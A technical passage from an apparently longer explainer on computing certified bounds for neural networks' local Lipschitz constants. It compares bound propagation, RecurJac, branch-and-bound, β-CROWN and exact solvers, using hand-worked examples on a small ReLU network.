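If the sign of J is certain, A is 1 or −1 and the bound is exact. If L and U are equal, J is a known constant and the program sets A to 0. For J between −1 and 1.5, the slope A is 0.2. A horizontal bound would be 1.5 across this range, even at J = −1, where |J| is only 1. The illustration in Shi and colleagues' appendix gives the slope for this range as 1/3, which is the correct slope for [−1, 2].

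The method only has to bound the norm from above, so it needs no lower bound on |J|. This avoids having to choose a slope for the lower line, another choice with no best answer. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), the line αJ is a valid lower bound for every α between −1 and 1.

Since |J| = max(J, 0) − min(J, 0), the chord is also the upper line for the product in Proposition 3 minus the lower one. It is the tightest valid upper line for the same reason: any valid upper line must be at least |L| at J = L and at least |U| at J = U.

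Adding up the chords for all entries in a row gives a linear upper bound on the sum of their absolute values. The final backward pass starts from this bound, so a neuron that influences several Jacobian entries gets a single combined coefficient, in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. Bounding each entry separately and adding up the largest absolute values would miss this cancellation.

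For a network with several outputs, Shi and colleagues bound each row of the Jacobian separately and take the largest bound, so they do not have to relax the maximum. This split is exact, because the largest row sum is the same whether one maximises over rows or over inputs first. A program can process the rows as a batch. To bound how fast the difference between two class scores changes, it can replace the last weight matrix with the difference between its two corresponding rows, which leaves a network with one output.

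### The example network from end to end

On the full square, all four neurons of the example network are unstable, and the entries of J_2 are

y_a = s_c − s_d, between −1 and 1, and y_b = s_c + s_d, between 0 and 2.

Let p = y_a·s_a and q = y_b·s_b be the products at neurons a and b. The first weight matrix turns them into the two entries of the gradient, p + q and p − q. Since y_b is never negative, the lines for q are exact: 0 ≤ q ≤ y_b. The sign of y_a is uncertain, so p gets the sloping lines:

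(y_a − 1)/2 ≤ p ≤ (y_a + 1)/2.

For the first gradient entry, the upper lines give

p + q ≤ (y_a + 1)/2 + y_b = 1.5·s_c + 0.5·s_d + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

The lower lines give p + q ≥ (s_c − s_d − 1)/2, which is at least −1. The corresponding calculation for p − q gives [−2.5, 1]. Each range is too wide by 0.5, since free slopes can only produce values in [−1, 2] for p + q and [−2, 1] for p − q. The excess comes from neuron a. When s_c and s_d are both 1, y_a is zero and p must be zero too, but the upper line allows p = 0.5.

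These ranges alone would limit the sum of absolute values to 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. That total is impossible because the first entry reaches 2.5 only when p = 0.5, and the second reaches −2.5 only when p = −0.5.

The norm bound removes the contradiction. For the range [−1, 2.5], the chord has slope 3/7 and intercept 10/7. For [−2.5, 1], it has slope −3/7 and the same intercept. Adding the two gives

|p + q| + |p − q| ≤ (3/7)(p + q) − (3/7)(p − q) + 20/7 = (6/7)q + 20/7.

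Neuron a's contribution, p, cancels. Since q ≤ y_b = s_c + s_d ≤ 2, the bound is 12/7 + 20/7 = 32/7, or about 4.57. The true local Lipschitz constant is 4, and the product of the layers' norms is 8.

Although p is absent from the final expression, relaxing neuron a still causes the remaining error, because it widened the two entry ranges that determine the chords. With the ranges [−1, 2] and [−2, 1], the chords would have slopes 1/3 and −1/3, and both intercepts would be 4/3. The bound would then be (2/3)q + 8/3, which is at most 4, the exact value.

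Another way to get the exact value here is to avoid the chords. A sum of absolute values is the largest of the sums that result from putting a plus or minus sign in front of each entry. With two entries, these sums are 2p, 2q, −2p and −2q. The lines above bound them by 2, 4, 2 and 0, so the maximum is 4. The chords need only one pass per output, whereas the number of sign combinations doubles with every input whose gradient entry has an uncertain sign, and an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

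### Activations other than ReLU

Smooth activations such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, have slopes that change continuously with the pre-activation z. Shi and colleagues extend the method to them by computing the smallest and largest slope that the pre-activation bounds allow. Call these l′ and u′. The product then satisfies

min(l′J, u′J) ≤ J·s ≤ max(l′J, u′J).

Each boundary again consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, like the graph of a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope where ReLU is flat. For L < 0 < U, the upper line joins (L, l′L) to (U, u′U), and the lower line joins (L, u′L) to (U, l′U). The same endpoint argument shows that these lines are optimal. The area between them is (u′ − l′)(U − L)²/2, which matches the ReLU result when l′ = 0 and u′ = 1.

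For a tanh neuron with a pre-activation between 1 and 2, the slope of tanh ranges from about 0.07 to 0.42. If J is between −1 and 1, the upper and lower lines are roughly 0.245·J + 0.175 and 0.245·J − 0.175. They enclose an area of 0.7, compared with 2 for an unstable ReLU neuron.

The forward pass also has to change, because the pre-activation bounds depend on lines above and below the activation itself. Where a sigmoid bends in only one direction, LeCates and Wu use a chord on one side and a tangent on the other. If the interval includes the inflection point and the chord crosses the curve, they use two tangents, each passing through one end of the curve on that interval.

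As the input ball shrinks, the slope range of a smooth activation narrows, and the final bound approaches the norm of the gradient at the centre. Even on a tiny ball, though, almost every neuron with a smooth activation has an uncertain slope, so nearly every product needs a relaxation. An unstable ReLU neuron, by contrast, keeps the full slope range [0, 1] as long as its kink remains inside the ball.

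A fixed range [l′, u′] doesn't show which slope goes with which pre-activation z. Lines that bound the slope as a function of z keep some of this information. For example, between z = 1 and z = 2, the curve of tanh's slope lies below the chord joining its end points and above its tangent at z = 1.5. The gap between these two lines averages about 0.065, less than a fifth of the width of the fixed range.

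*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) uses lines of this kind for networks that approximate solutions of differential equations, and bounds the products with McCormick relaxation. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues apply the same idea to networks intended as proof that a controlled system stays within a safe set of states. They start at the last layer and multiply in one earlier layer at a time, rewriting the bounds in terms of that layer's pre-activations. This gives upper and lower bounds on every Jacobian entry as linear functions of the input x. By contrast, Shi and colleagues' final expression no longer contains x, so the dependence of different slopes on the same input is lost.

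The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), so a verifier could bound it with lines by combining its existing relaxations of tanh and of the square. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found the result too loose and derived lines directly from the shape of the slope function, which is a bell curve. Near the peak the curve bends downwards, so the chord is the lower line and a tangent is the upper one. In the tails it bends upwards, so the two are swapped. If an interval covers part of the peak and part of a tail, the choice of lines depends on where tangents through the curve's endpoints on that interval touch the curve.

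Products remain difficult when both factors depend on the input. To prove that a physical system settles into a stable state, Li and colleagues had to bound the product of a network's gradient and the system's equations of motion. Their verifier took three to four seconds for each of six systems with two state variables, but about 21 hours for a cart-pole with four. For systems with six state variables, they could formally prove only a limited property of one quadrotor model, which they attribute to loose bounds on these products.

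## How does the method differ from RecurJac?

The horizontal lines of the previous section come from RecurJac, the closest predecessor of the bound-propagation method. Both methods take forward bounds on the pre-activations and then bound the matrices J_i, working backward from the output. They differ mainly in how they handle entries whose sign is uncertain, where RecurJac keeps only a minimum and a maximum. Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh worked on both methods and on an earlier algorithm, Fast-Lip.

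### Fast-Lip and the trouble with ranges

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lip and the output-bounding method Fast-Lin. Fast-Lip bounds a network's Jacobian to obtain a local Lipschitz constant. Weng and colleagues report useful certificates within a minute for networks with up to seven layers or more than 10,000 neurons.

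Fast-Lip applies only to ReLU networks and works layer by layer. According to *RecurJac*, Fast-Lip's bounds loosen quickly with depth, and it gives non-trivial robustness certificates only for networks with fewer than four layers.

A calculation that passes only ranges from one layer to the next shows how such looseness can arise. On the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.35, 0.5), neurons a and d of the example network are active, so the entries of J_2 are s_c − 1, between −1 and 0, and s_c + 1, between 1 and 2. The second entry of the gradient is

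(s_c − 1) − (s_c + 1)·s_b.

With the two ranges alone, the best lower bound is −1 − 2 = −3. The expression can't reach −3, because the −1 requires s_c = 0 and the 2 requires s_c = 1. Its true minimum over free slopes is −2, which it equals for every value of s_c when s_b = 1. RecurJac finds the −2 because it expands the entries before bounding them.

### RecurJac's two rules

For the last two layers, each entry of J_{n−1} is a sum over neurons, where each term is the product of a weight from W_n, a slope, and a weight from W_{n−1}. RecurJac assumes slopes are never negative, so the product of the two weights determines the sign of the term. For an upper bound, it uses the largest possible slope where this product is positive and the smallest where it is negative. For a lower bound, it does the opposite. Each slope occurs only once in the sum, so the result is exact if each slope can vary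 freely within its range. On the full square, this gives [−1, 1] for y_a = s_c − s_d and [0, 2] for y_b = s_c + s_d.

In earlier layers, a term has the form J·s·w, where J is an entry from the layer above, s is a slope and w is a weight. J now varies over the region, and an earlier step has found its range [L, U].

If J cannot change sign, the sign of J·w is known, so RecurJac can again choose the largest or smallest slope. This leaves J times a fixed number. RecurJac then writes J as a sum over the neurons of the next layer and multiplies the fixed numbers into that layer's weights, which merges two weight matrices and the slopes between them into one matrix. It now has to bound the Jacobian of a network with one layer fewer, so it calls itself. Upper and lower bounds need different slopes, so each has its own merged matrix.

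In the calculation above, the signs of both entries of J_2 are known. The merged weight for c is 1 − 1 = 0, so s_c cancels and the lower bound is −2.

If L < 0 < U, the best slope depends on the unknown sign of J. RecurJac then uses the interval

L·u′ ≤ J·s ≤ U·u′,

where u′ is the largest possible slope. It multiplies the appropriate end by w and adds the result to the total as a constant. The recursion does not expand this entry, so any cancellation with other terms is lost.

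RecurJac treats the norm similarly. It adds up the gradient entries whose signs are known, negating the negative ones, and bounds this sum with one more recursive call. For every other entry, it adds the larger of |L| and |U|. For norms other than ℓ∞, it takes the norm of the matrix containing the largest possible absolute value of each entry.

### Cost and assumptions

*RecurJac* states that its algorithm needs at most n times as much computation as Fast-Lip for a network with n layers, since the recursion for each layer may run through all the later ones. A forward version starts from the first layer instead. It often gives slightly better results because pre-activation bounds are usually tighter in early layers. However, it needs one run per input instead of one per output, which is slow for images.

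On a ten-layer network for CIFAR-10, with hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons, the backward version took 10.5 seconds per Lipschitz constant on one processor core. Fast-Lip (apparently misprinted as "FastLin") took 2.4 seconds, and two forward variants took one hour and five hours.

RecurJac assumes that the activation function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, with a slope between 0 and some constant. ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh meet these conditions, but GELU does not because its slope is negative for some inputs. The general relaxation of Shi and colleagues also holds for negative slopes.

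Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, has to be rewritten first. *RecurJac* uses the identity

max(h1, h2) = σ(h1 − h2) + σ(h2) − σ(−h2)

and applies it repeatedly for larger groups. The last two terms add up to h2 but share a kink at zero, so free slopes loosen the bound there just as they do for 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x).

### What the original experiments showed

The first of three sets of experiments in *RecurJac* compared local constants on four networks with five to ten layers. On small balls, RecurJac's bounds were well below Fast-Lip's, sometimes by a factor of about 100. As the ball grew, the bounds levelled off at a value that also bounds the global constant. This value was still orders of magnitude below the product of the layers' norms. Because the experiments used only one randomly chosen image per dataset, the size of the advantage on a typical image remains uncertain.

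The second part certified robustness on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, for networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. Instead of multiplying one constant by the radius, RecurJac adds up the constants of successively larger balls:

|f(x) − f(x0)| ≤ ∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt, for every x within distance R of x0,

where L(t) is the local Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius t around x0. In the example network, the constant around (0.3, 0.1) is 2 up to radius 0.2 and 4 just beyond it. For R = 0.3, a single constant limits the change in output to 4·0.3 = 1.2, but the integral limits it to 2·0.2 + 4·0.1 = 0.8. The experiments replaced the integral with a sum over 30 steps, which is slightly higher and therefore still sound.

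The table gives the average certified radius over 100 images when the rival class has the second-highest score. Adversarial training means the network also learned from images deliberately perturbed by up to 0.3 per pixel.

| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | ordinary | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 3 layers | adversarial | 0.096 | 0.116 |
| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.016 | 0.021 |
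| 4 layers | adversarial | 0.042 | 0.074 |

RecurJac's radius is larger in every row, by 74 per cent in the last. *RecurJac* presents the larger radii after adversarial training as evidence that this defence works. These radii are still far below 0.3, the size of the perturbations used in training, so they do not certify the networks against perturbations that large.

The third part looked for regions without stationary points (points where the gradient is zero). If the bounds show that at least one entry of the gradient is nonzero throughout a ball, the ball contains no stationary point. On leaky-ReLU networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer, the average radius of the largest such ball was infinite for two layers and fell steadily as the depth rose to ten. *RecurJac* concludes that the search for the smallest adversarial perturbation becomes harder with depth. But the bounds also loosen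 with depth, which would shrink the certified radius even if the stationary points were no closer.

### The example network: 6 instead of 4

On the full square, the two gradient entries of the example network are p + q and p − q, where p = y_a·s_a and q = y_b·s_b. The range of y_b is [0, 2], so RecurJac keeps the linear bounds 0 ≤ q ≤ y_b. The range of y_a is [−1, 1], so it bounds p by the interval [−1, 1]. The upper bound on p + q is therefore 1 + 2 = 3, and the lower bound is −1. The bounds on p − q are −3 and 1.

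Both entries have an uncertain sign, so each contributes its largest absolute value to the norm, giving a bound of 3 + 3 = 6. The true constant is 4, and the bound-propagation method gives 32/7, or about 4.57. All four neurons are already unstable on the square, so a larger region cannot raise these bounds. RecurJac's bound on the global constant is therefore also 6, compared with 8 for the product of norms.

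The loss has two causes. First, the interval for p allows p = 1 together with q = 2, although y_a can only be 1 when s_d = 0 and y_b can only be 2 when s_d = 1. This widens the entry ranges. Second, the horizontal bound on the absolute value then allows the first entry to be 3, which needs p = 1, while the second entry is −3, which needs p = −1.

Replacing one rule at a time separates their effects. If we keep the interval for p but use chords for the norm, the chords for [−1, 3] and [−3, 1] have slopes ½ and −½, and both have intercept 1.5. Their sum is q + 3, which is at most 5. If we use the sloping lines for p but keep the norm's horizontal bounds, the result is also 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.

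| Relaxation of p | Horizontal bound on the absolute value | Chord |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal lines | 6 | 5 |
| Sloping lines | 5 | 4.57 |

### RecurJac as a special case

Shi and colleagues prove that RecurJac is linear bound propagation with looser linear bounds. They remove branch-and-bound from their method, give it RecurJac's slope bounds, and replace the sloping lines that bound J·s with the constant bounds L·u′ ≤ J·s ≤ U·u′ wherever L < 0 < U. It then computes the same range as RecurJac for every Jacobian entry.

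The proof goes layer by layer from the output. Both procedures start with J_n = W_n, which needs no relaxation. At J_{n−1}, every entry from the layer above is a known weight, so its sign is known. In that case the lines give the largest or smallest slope, which is the same rule RecurJac uses for the last two layers.

For the remaining layers, suppose that the ranges agree for J_{k+1} and all later matrices. To bound an entry of J_k from below, linear propagation treats the neurons in three groups:

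- Where J is never negative, it uses the smallest slope if the weight w is positive and the largest if w is negative.
- Where J is never positive, it uses the largest slope if w is positive and the smallest if w is negative.
- Where the sign of J is uncertain, it uses the constant L·u′·w or U·u′·w, whichever is negative.

The constants are the same as RecurJac's. In the other two groups, linear propagation substitutes the expression for J_{k+1} and multiplies the coefficients into the next weight matrix. RecurJac forms its merged matrix the same way, so the two lower bounds are equal. The same argument with the slopes exchanged shows that the upper bounds are equal, and induction extends the result to all layers.

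The proof covers the entries of the Jacobian, but the same pattern holds for the norm. Where an entry's sign is uncertain, RecurJac bounds its absolute value from above with a horizontal line instead of the chord.

Given the same slope ranges, the bound-propagation method can never return a higher bound than RecurJac. Its bound for a sum is at most the total of the bounds it would compute for the separate terms. For a single uncertain term, the sloping line goes no higher than the horizontal one, because the same procedure found the range [L, U]. RecurJac's lower bound in the depth-two test must therefore have another explanation, perhaps that the two programs started from different forward bounds.

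### Intervals where none are needed

RecurJac chooses between its two rules based only on the sign of J, so it uses an interval even for an active neuron, where s = 1 and J·s = J. Shi and colleagues point out that this loosens the bounds further. The interval doesn't loosen the bounds at an inactive neuron, because u′ = 0 makes both of its endpoints zero.

For example, in the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0), neurons a and b are active, while c and d are unstable. The gradient is (y_a + y_b, y_a − y_b), which simplifies to (2s_c, −2s_d). Linear propagation accounts for this cancellation and returns 4, the true constant. RecurJac replaces y_a with [−1, 1] because its sign is uncertain, obtains the entry ranges [−1, 3] and [−3, 1] as before, and returns 6.

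The forward version of RecurJac also gives 4 on this ball. It begins with the product W_2Δ_1W_1, which is a constant matrix because a and b are both active.

### Where the two methods agree

| Region | True constant | Bound propagation | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.1 around (0.9, 0.2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Radius 0.1 around (0.35, 0.5) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
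| Full square | 4 | 4.57 | 6 |

On the first ball, no neuron is unstable, so both methods are exact. The same is true of any small enough ball around almost every centre. On the second ball, neither entry of J_2 can change sign, so both methods use the same lines to bound the products, and both bounds are loose by the same factor of two because the slopes are allowed to vary freely. The third ball is centred where the kinks of c and d cross, so shrinking it does not help RecurJac.

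As a region grows, more neurons become unstable and the ranges of the Jacobian entries widen. Once a range includes zero, RecurJac replaces the entry with an interval. This widens the ranges one layer closer to the input, so more of them are likely to include zero. A deeper network has more layers where this can happen. RecurJac also lets every uncertain entry in a sum take its worst value at once, even if those values require contradictory slopes. The paper's method bounds the entries with sloping lines, which keep part of each entry's dependence on the later slopes and so remove some of these contradictions.

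Shi and colleagues' measurements on small networks follow this pattern. On one three-layer network, the two bounds were equal at radius 0.01, but RecurJac's was about 60 per cent higher at radius 0.2. RecurJac's bound was more than five times as high on another network at depth eight.

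## What does branch-and-bound add?

Most of the looseness in the bounds so far comes from unstable neurons. Branch-and-bound removes the relaxation at one such neuron by treating its two extreme slopes, 0 and 1, as separate cases. It then bounds the Jacobian norm in each case and splits the cases with the highest bounds again. Each split adds computation, so Shi and colleagues make branch-and-bound an optional last stage for when time allows.

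### The algorithm

A case is a list of lower and upper bounds on every pre-activation. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put one case in a pool, with the bounds from the forward pass, and bound its Jacobian norm.
2. Take the B cases with the highest bounds from the pool, where B is a chosen batch size.
3. In each of them, pick the unstable neuron with the highest score (explained below).
4. Replace the case with two copies. In one copy the neuron's pre-activation stays just below zero, so its slope is 0. In the other it stays just above zero, so its slope is 1.
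5. Bound the norm in both copies and put them in the pool.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the time limit, or until there is nothing left to split.
7. Report the highest bound in the pool.

"Just below" and "just above" zero mean about 10⁻⁹ away from it. The gap between the copies doesn't matter for a ReLU network because, with all other slopes fixed, the norm is a convex function of one neuron's slope. It is therefore largest at a slope of 0 or 1, and the two copies cover both.

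The result is a valid upper bound whenever the program stops. The two copies of a case together cover everything the original covered, so every possible combination of slopes belongs to some case in the pool. The true constant therefore can't exceed the highest bound in the pool, and stopping early only gives a looser bound. A copy's bound can occasionally be higher than the original's, because tighter lines sometimes lead to a looser final bound. The original's bound still holds for the copy, so the program can keep the smaller of the two.

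The highest bound in the pool determines the overall bound, so step 2 starts with the subproblem that has it. The exact solver LipBaB and its extension *ExLipBaB* (2026) also split the subproblem with the largest upper bound, but each of their subproblems corresponds to a polyhedron of inputs.

### Choosing a neuron

Trying every possible split would require two new bounds per unstable neuron in every case. Shi and colleagues instead estimate the benefit with a score:

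score = ½(U − L)² × coefficient.

Here [L, U] is the range of the neuron's Jacobian entry J. The first factor is the area between the two lines that bound J·s, which a split removes. The second is the entry's coefficient in the final linear bound on the norm, which measures how strongly an error in J·s affects the result. The pass that bounded the case has already computed both factors, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

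The formula gives the exact area only if the range of J includes zero. If J runs from 1 to 2, for example, the lines 0 and J enclose an area of 1.5, but the formula gives 0.5. In the last hidden layer, J is a known weight, so U equals L and the formula, taken literally, gives every neuron a score of zero, however uncertain its slope is.

### A greedy choice on the example network

Shi and colleagues give no worked example of branching, so the numbers below are hand-calculated. On the full square, the bound before any split is 32/7, or about 4.57, and the true constant is 4. The table shows the effect of splitting each neuron first.

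| Neuron | Bound with slope 0 | Bound with slope 1 | Higher of the two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 13/3 | 13/3 | 12/7 |
| c | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| d | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The gradient entries are p + q and p − q, where p = y_a·s_a and q = y_b·s_b. If a is inactive, p is zero and the norm is 2q, which is at most 4. If a is active, p equals y_a and needs no relaxation, and the entry ranges shrink to [−1, 2] and [−2, 1]. For these ranges, the chords give a bound of 4, as the earlier calculation showed.

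Splitting b leaves the relaxation of p in place. If b is inactive, both entries equal p and the norm is at most 2. If b is active, the entries range over [−0.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 0.5]. The chords then bound the norm by (4/3)q + 5/3, which can reach 13/3, or about 4.33.

Neuron b nevertheless has the highest score. The ranges of y_a and y_b both have width 2, so both areas are 2. In the bound before the split, (6/7)q + 20/7, the coefficient of q is 6/7 and p has cancelled, so b scores 12/7 and a scores zero. A greedy program therefore starts by splitting b, the only neuron whose split does not reach the exact value. It must then split any one of the other neurons to bring the bound in the remaining case down to 4.

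The score fails here because it counts only a neuron's direct effect on the final expression, while neuron a also has an indirect effect through the entry ranges. Splitting neuron a helps only if the program recomputes those ranges for each new case, as this calculation does. If the program kept the original ranges, no number of splits would bring the bound below 32/7, because the case with all four slopes equal to 1 would still give that value.

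The program computes only upper bounds, so even when its bound reaches 4, it cannot confirm that this is the true constant and would keep splitting. Evaluating the gradient at (0.9, 0.2), where its norm is 4, would provide the matching lower bound.

### What the split does not enforce

According to Shi and colleagues, a split makes the slope of the chosen neuron certain "with other neurons unchanged". But a split also restricts the input. For instance, neuron b is active only where x1 > x2, and this can determine the state of other neurons. If the program changes only b's bounds, it loses that information.

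In the half of the full square where neuron a is inactive, a outputs zero, so the pre-activation of d is −b, which is never positive. Neuron d is therefore inactive too, and the true constant in this half is 2. The bound is 4 only because d still counts as unstable. A new forward pass with a's output set to zero would mark d as inactive and lower the bound to 2.

The loss can affect the final answer. On the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.35, 0.5), where free slopes give 4 instead of 2, splitting both unstable neurons doesn't remove the error. No input in the ball makes b and c both active, but the program still counts that case's norm of 4. A new forward pass with b active would help here too. It would show that c's pre-activation, 2x1 − 1, is at most −0.1, which proves c inactive and lowers the bound to 2.

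### Carrying the split as a constraint

A new forward pass isn't always enough, because its last step still maximises over the whole ball, including inputs that contradict the split. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two inputs x and y between −1 and 1. Earlier propagation methods bound x + y between −2 and 2 but can't use a condition such as x − y ≥ 0 that comes from splitting another neuron. Linear programming solvers can use such conditions, but they are much slower and hard to run on graphics processors.

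Their method, β-CROWN, adds a multiple of the constrained quantity to the linear expression. Consider the example network on the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, −0.35), in the case where a is inactive. Since b is active throughout this ball, the pre-activation of c is x1 − x2 − 1. Its maximum over the ball is 0.05, so c appears to be unstable. But the case contains only inputs with x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and for these inputs every β ≥ 0 satisfies

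x1 − x2 − 1 ≤ x1 − x2 − 1 − β(x1 + x2).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is −2x2 − 1, which is at most −0.1 on the ball. Neuron c is therefore inactive, and the bound on the Jacobian norm in this case drops from 2 to 0, the norm's true value.

The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for building a constraint into an optimisation problem. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, and β = 0 gives the ordinary CROWN bound. The program can therefore improve β with a few gradient steps and stop at any time.

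The multipliers also identify cases that contain no inputs. On the ball around (0.35, 0.5), the case with b and c both active requires 2x1 − 1 ≥ 0, but 2x1 − 1 never exceeds −0.1 there. Adding β(2x1 − 1) to an upper bound of 4 gives at most 4 − 0.1β, which falls without limit as β grows, so the case must be empty.

Wang and colleagues prove that branch-and-bound with β-CROWN is complete for output properties of ReLU networks, meaning it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Branch-and-bound with plain CROWN is not complete on its own, because it fails to detect some cases that contain no inputs and needs a linear programming solver to rule them out.

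In tests on 100 properties of a deep CIFAR-10 network, an earlier verifier that used CROWN without split constraints needed 2,455 branches and 106 seconds on average. β-CROWN with a simple branching rule needed 205 branches and 6 seconds. On a different network, β-CROWN with this rule used about four times as many branches as the earlier verifier but only a third of the time. The split constraints may not account for all of the difference, since the programs can differ in other ways.

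These experiments bound outputs. The final expression contains the input x, so a constraint on x can lower it directly. In Shi and colleagues' backward graph for a ReLU network, the final expression doesn't contain x. A split constraint could therefore help only by tightening the forward bounds enough to make more neurons stable, or by showing that some cases contain no inputs. The Jacobian bounds of Vertovec and colleagues remain linear functions of x, so constraints could also tighten them directly.

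### Is the result exact once every neuron is split?

Once branch-and-bound has made every possible split, no relaxation remains, and the reported bound is the largest norm possible when the slopes are chosen freely. This bound equals the true constant on the full square but is twice the true constant on the ball around (0.35, 0.5). Whether the bound is exact therefore depends on whether the program removes cases that contain no inputs.

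Shi and colleagues don't describe a step that does this. They claim only that branching tightens the bound. Their code builds partly on α,β-CROWN, which supports split constraints, but they don't report using these constraints for the Jacobian.

Their measurements suggest that some empty cases remain. Two runs on small networks ended after about 16 and 14 seconds, well before the 60-second limit, with bounds of 12.36 and 15.82, above the exact constants of 12.32 and 15.71. Under the stated stopping rule, a run ends early only when nothing is left to split, so empty cases would explain the excess, though Shi and colleagues don't discuss this. On another small network, branching reached the exact value.

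### A large gain on one network and almost none on another

Shi and colleagues tested branching on two MNIST networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. The table gives average bounds over the first 100 test images. The neuron counts follow from the layer sizes in the paper.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Before branching | After branching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 40 | 688.15 | 397.25 | 42% |
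| Convolutional, 4 layers | 8,972 | 5,473.03 | 5,458.84 | 0.3% |

The contrast persisted when Shi and colleagues trained each network five times from different random starting points. Branching lowered the average bound by 42 per cent for the fully connected network and 0.3 per cent for the convolutional one.

The likely reason is the number of unstable neurons, which the paper doesn't report. Ten rounds of splitting every case produce 1,024 cases, each with ten slopes fixed. Ten neurons are a quarter of the hidden neurons in the fully connected network but only about 0.1 per cent of those in the convolutional one. Even if just a tenth of the convolutional network's neurons were unstable, nearly 900 slopes would still be free in every case, and their relaxations would determine the bound. Each further round doubles the number of cases, so a longer time limit would fix few more slopes.

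The time needed to compute a single bound explains much less. The initial bound took about 5 seconds on the fully connected network and 8 seconds on the convolutional one, so both had most of the minute left for branching. Shi and colleagues turned branching off for their larger networks, on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, to save time.

### Splitting other functions

The only sensible place to split a ReLU neuron is at zero, because its slope is known on each side. A smooth activation such as tanh has no such point, so each half still needs a relaxation after a split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, a framework for these functions. Before verification, GenBaB searches for the split point that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower linear bounds. It does this for many possible input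 ranges and stores the split points in a lookup table. It can also split the inputs of operations such as multiplication.

The choice of split point matters for Jacobians too. In the earlier tanh example, with a pre-activation between 1 and 2 and a Jacobian entry between −1 and 1, the lines for the product enclosed an area of 0.7. Splitting at the midpoint, 1.5, leaves areas of 0.48 and 0.22. Splitting at about 1.33 leaves 0.35 on each side, which is better if only the larger area matters.

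GenBaB also uses a new score to choose which neuron to split. An older rule for ReLU networks stops propagating the bound just before the neuron being considered and discards the remaining linear terms. GenBaB carries these terms to the input in one step, using linear bounds saved from the initial pass, and so estimates the bound after the split. For a small network with sine activations, Shi, Jin and colleagues verified the robustness of 4 of 100 images without branching and 9 with the older rule and midpoint splits. The new score raised this to 56, and adding optimised split points raised it to 60. The gains were much smaller where ReLU splits already worked well. For one vision transformer, splitting the other nonlinear operations as well raised the count from 47 to 49.

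When GenBaB estimates the benefit of splitting a neuron, it saves time by keeping the old bounds on all other neurons. Such an estimate would still show no benefit from splitting neuron a of the example network, because that benefit comes entirely from recomputing other ranges.

GenBaB's main experiments concern outputs, but it can split the inputs of a multiplication, which suggests another way to branch on a Jacobian. Shi and colleagues' 2022 method splits only pre-activations, but a program could also split the range of an uncertain Jacobian entry at zero. The sign of the entry is then known in each half, so the lines for its product with a slope are exact. On the full square, splitting y_a at zero gives a bound of 4 in both halves without fixing any slope.

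### Splitting the input region

Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial on control problems describes the α,β-CROWN verifier, which splits the input box into smaller boxes and can process tens of thousands of them at once on a GPU. The conditions it checks can contain Jacobians. It computes separate forward bounds for each box, so it accounts for how different slopes depend on the same input.

On the ball around (0.35, 0.5), this removes the error that remained after splitting every neuron. Cutting the square at x1 = 0.35, and then the right half at x2 = 0.5, gives three boxes. In the left box, b and c are both inactive. Only b is unstable in the lower right box, and only c is unstable in the upper right box. The bound is 2 in all three boxes, which is the true constant.

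Smaller boxes can't remove the error for 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), because its two kinks coincide. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Control problems often have only a few inputs, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving the range of each pixel once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

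## How close do the bounds come to the exact value?

Measuring the error of a bound requires the true constant, which exact solvers can compute for small networks. Shi and colleagues get the exact values in their tests from two such solvers, LipMIP and LipBaB. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, formulates the computation as a single optimisation problem. LipBaB divides the input region into ever smaller parts until the network is linear on the part that determines the constant.

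### LipMIP: one problem for both passes

A linear programme maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. In a mixed-integer programme, some of the variables may take only whole values, here 0 or 1. LipMIP uses such a variable s for the slope of each neuron. If the neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u, the inequalities

l(1 − s) ≤ z ≤ u·s

force z to be at least zero when s = 1 and at most zero when s = 0. The product P = J·s in the backward graph, with J between L and U, needs four more:

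L·s ≤ P ≤ U·s and J − U(1 − s) ≤ P ≤ J − L(1 − s).

The first pair gives P = 0 when s = 0, and the second pair gives P = J when s = 1. A ReLU's output is z·s, so the same four inequalities describe the forward pass. Each absolute value in the norm needs one more 0-or-1 variable for the sign of its entry. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* proves that the optimum of a programme of this type is the local Lipschitz constant, for one output and the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. Jordan and Dimakis also describe an extension to several outputs.

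LipMIP includes the input x among its variables. No input in the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.35, 0.5) makes both b and c active, so the inequalities rule out s_b = s_c = 1. LipMIP therefore returns the true constant, 2, whereas letting the slopes vary freely gives 4.

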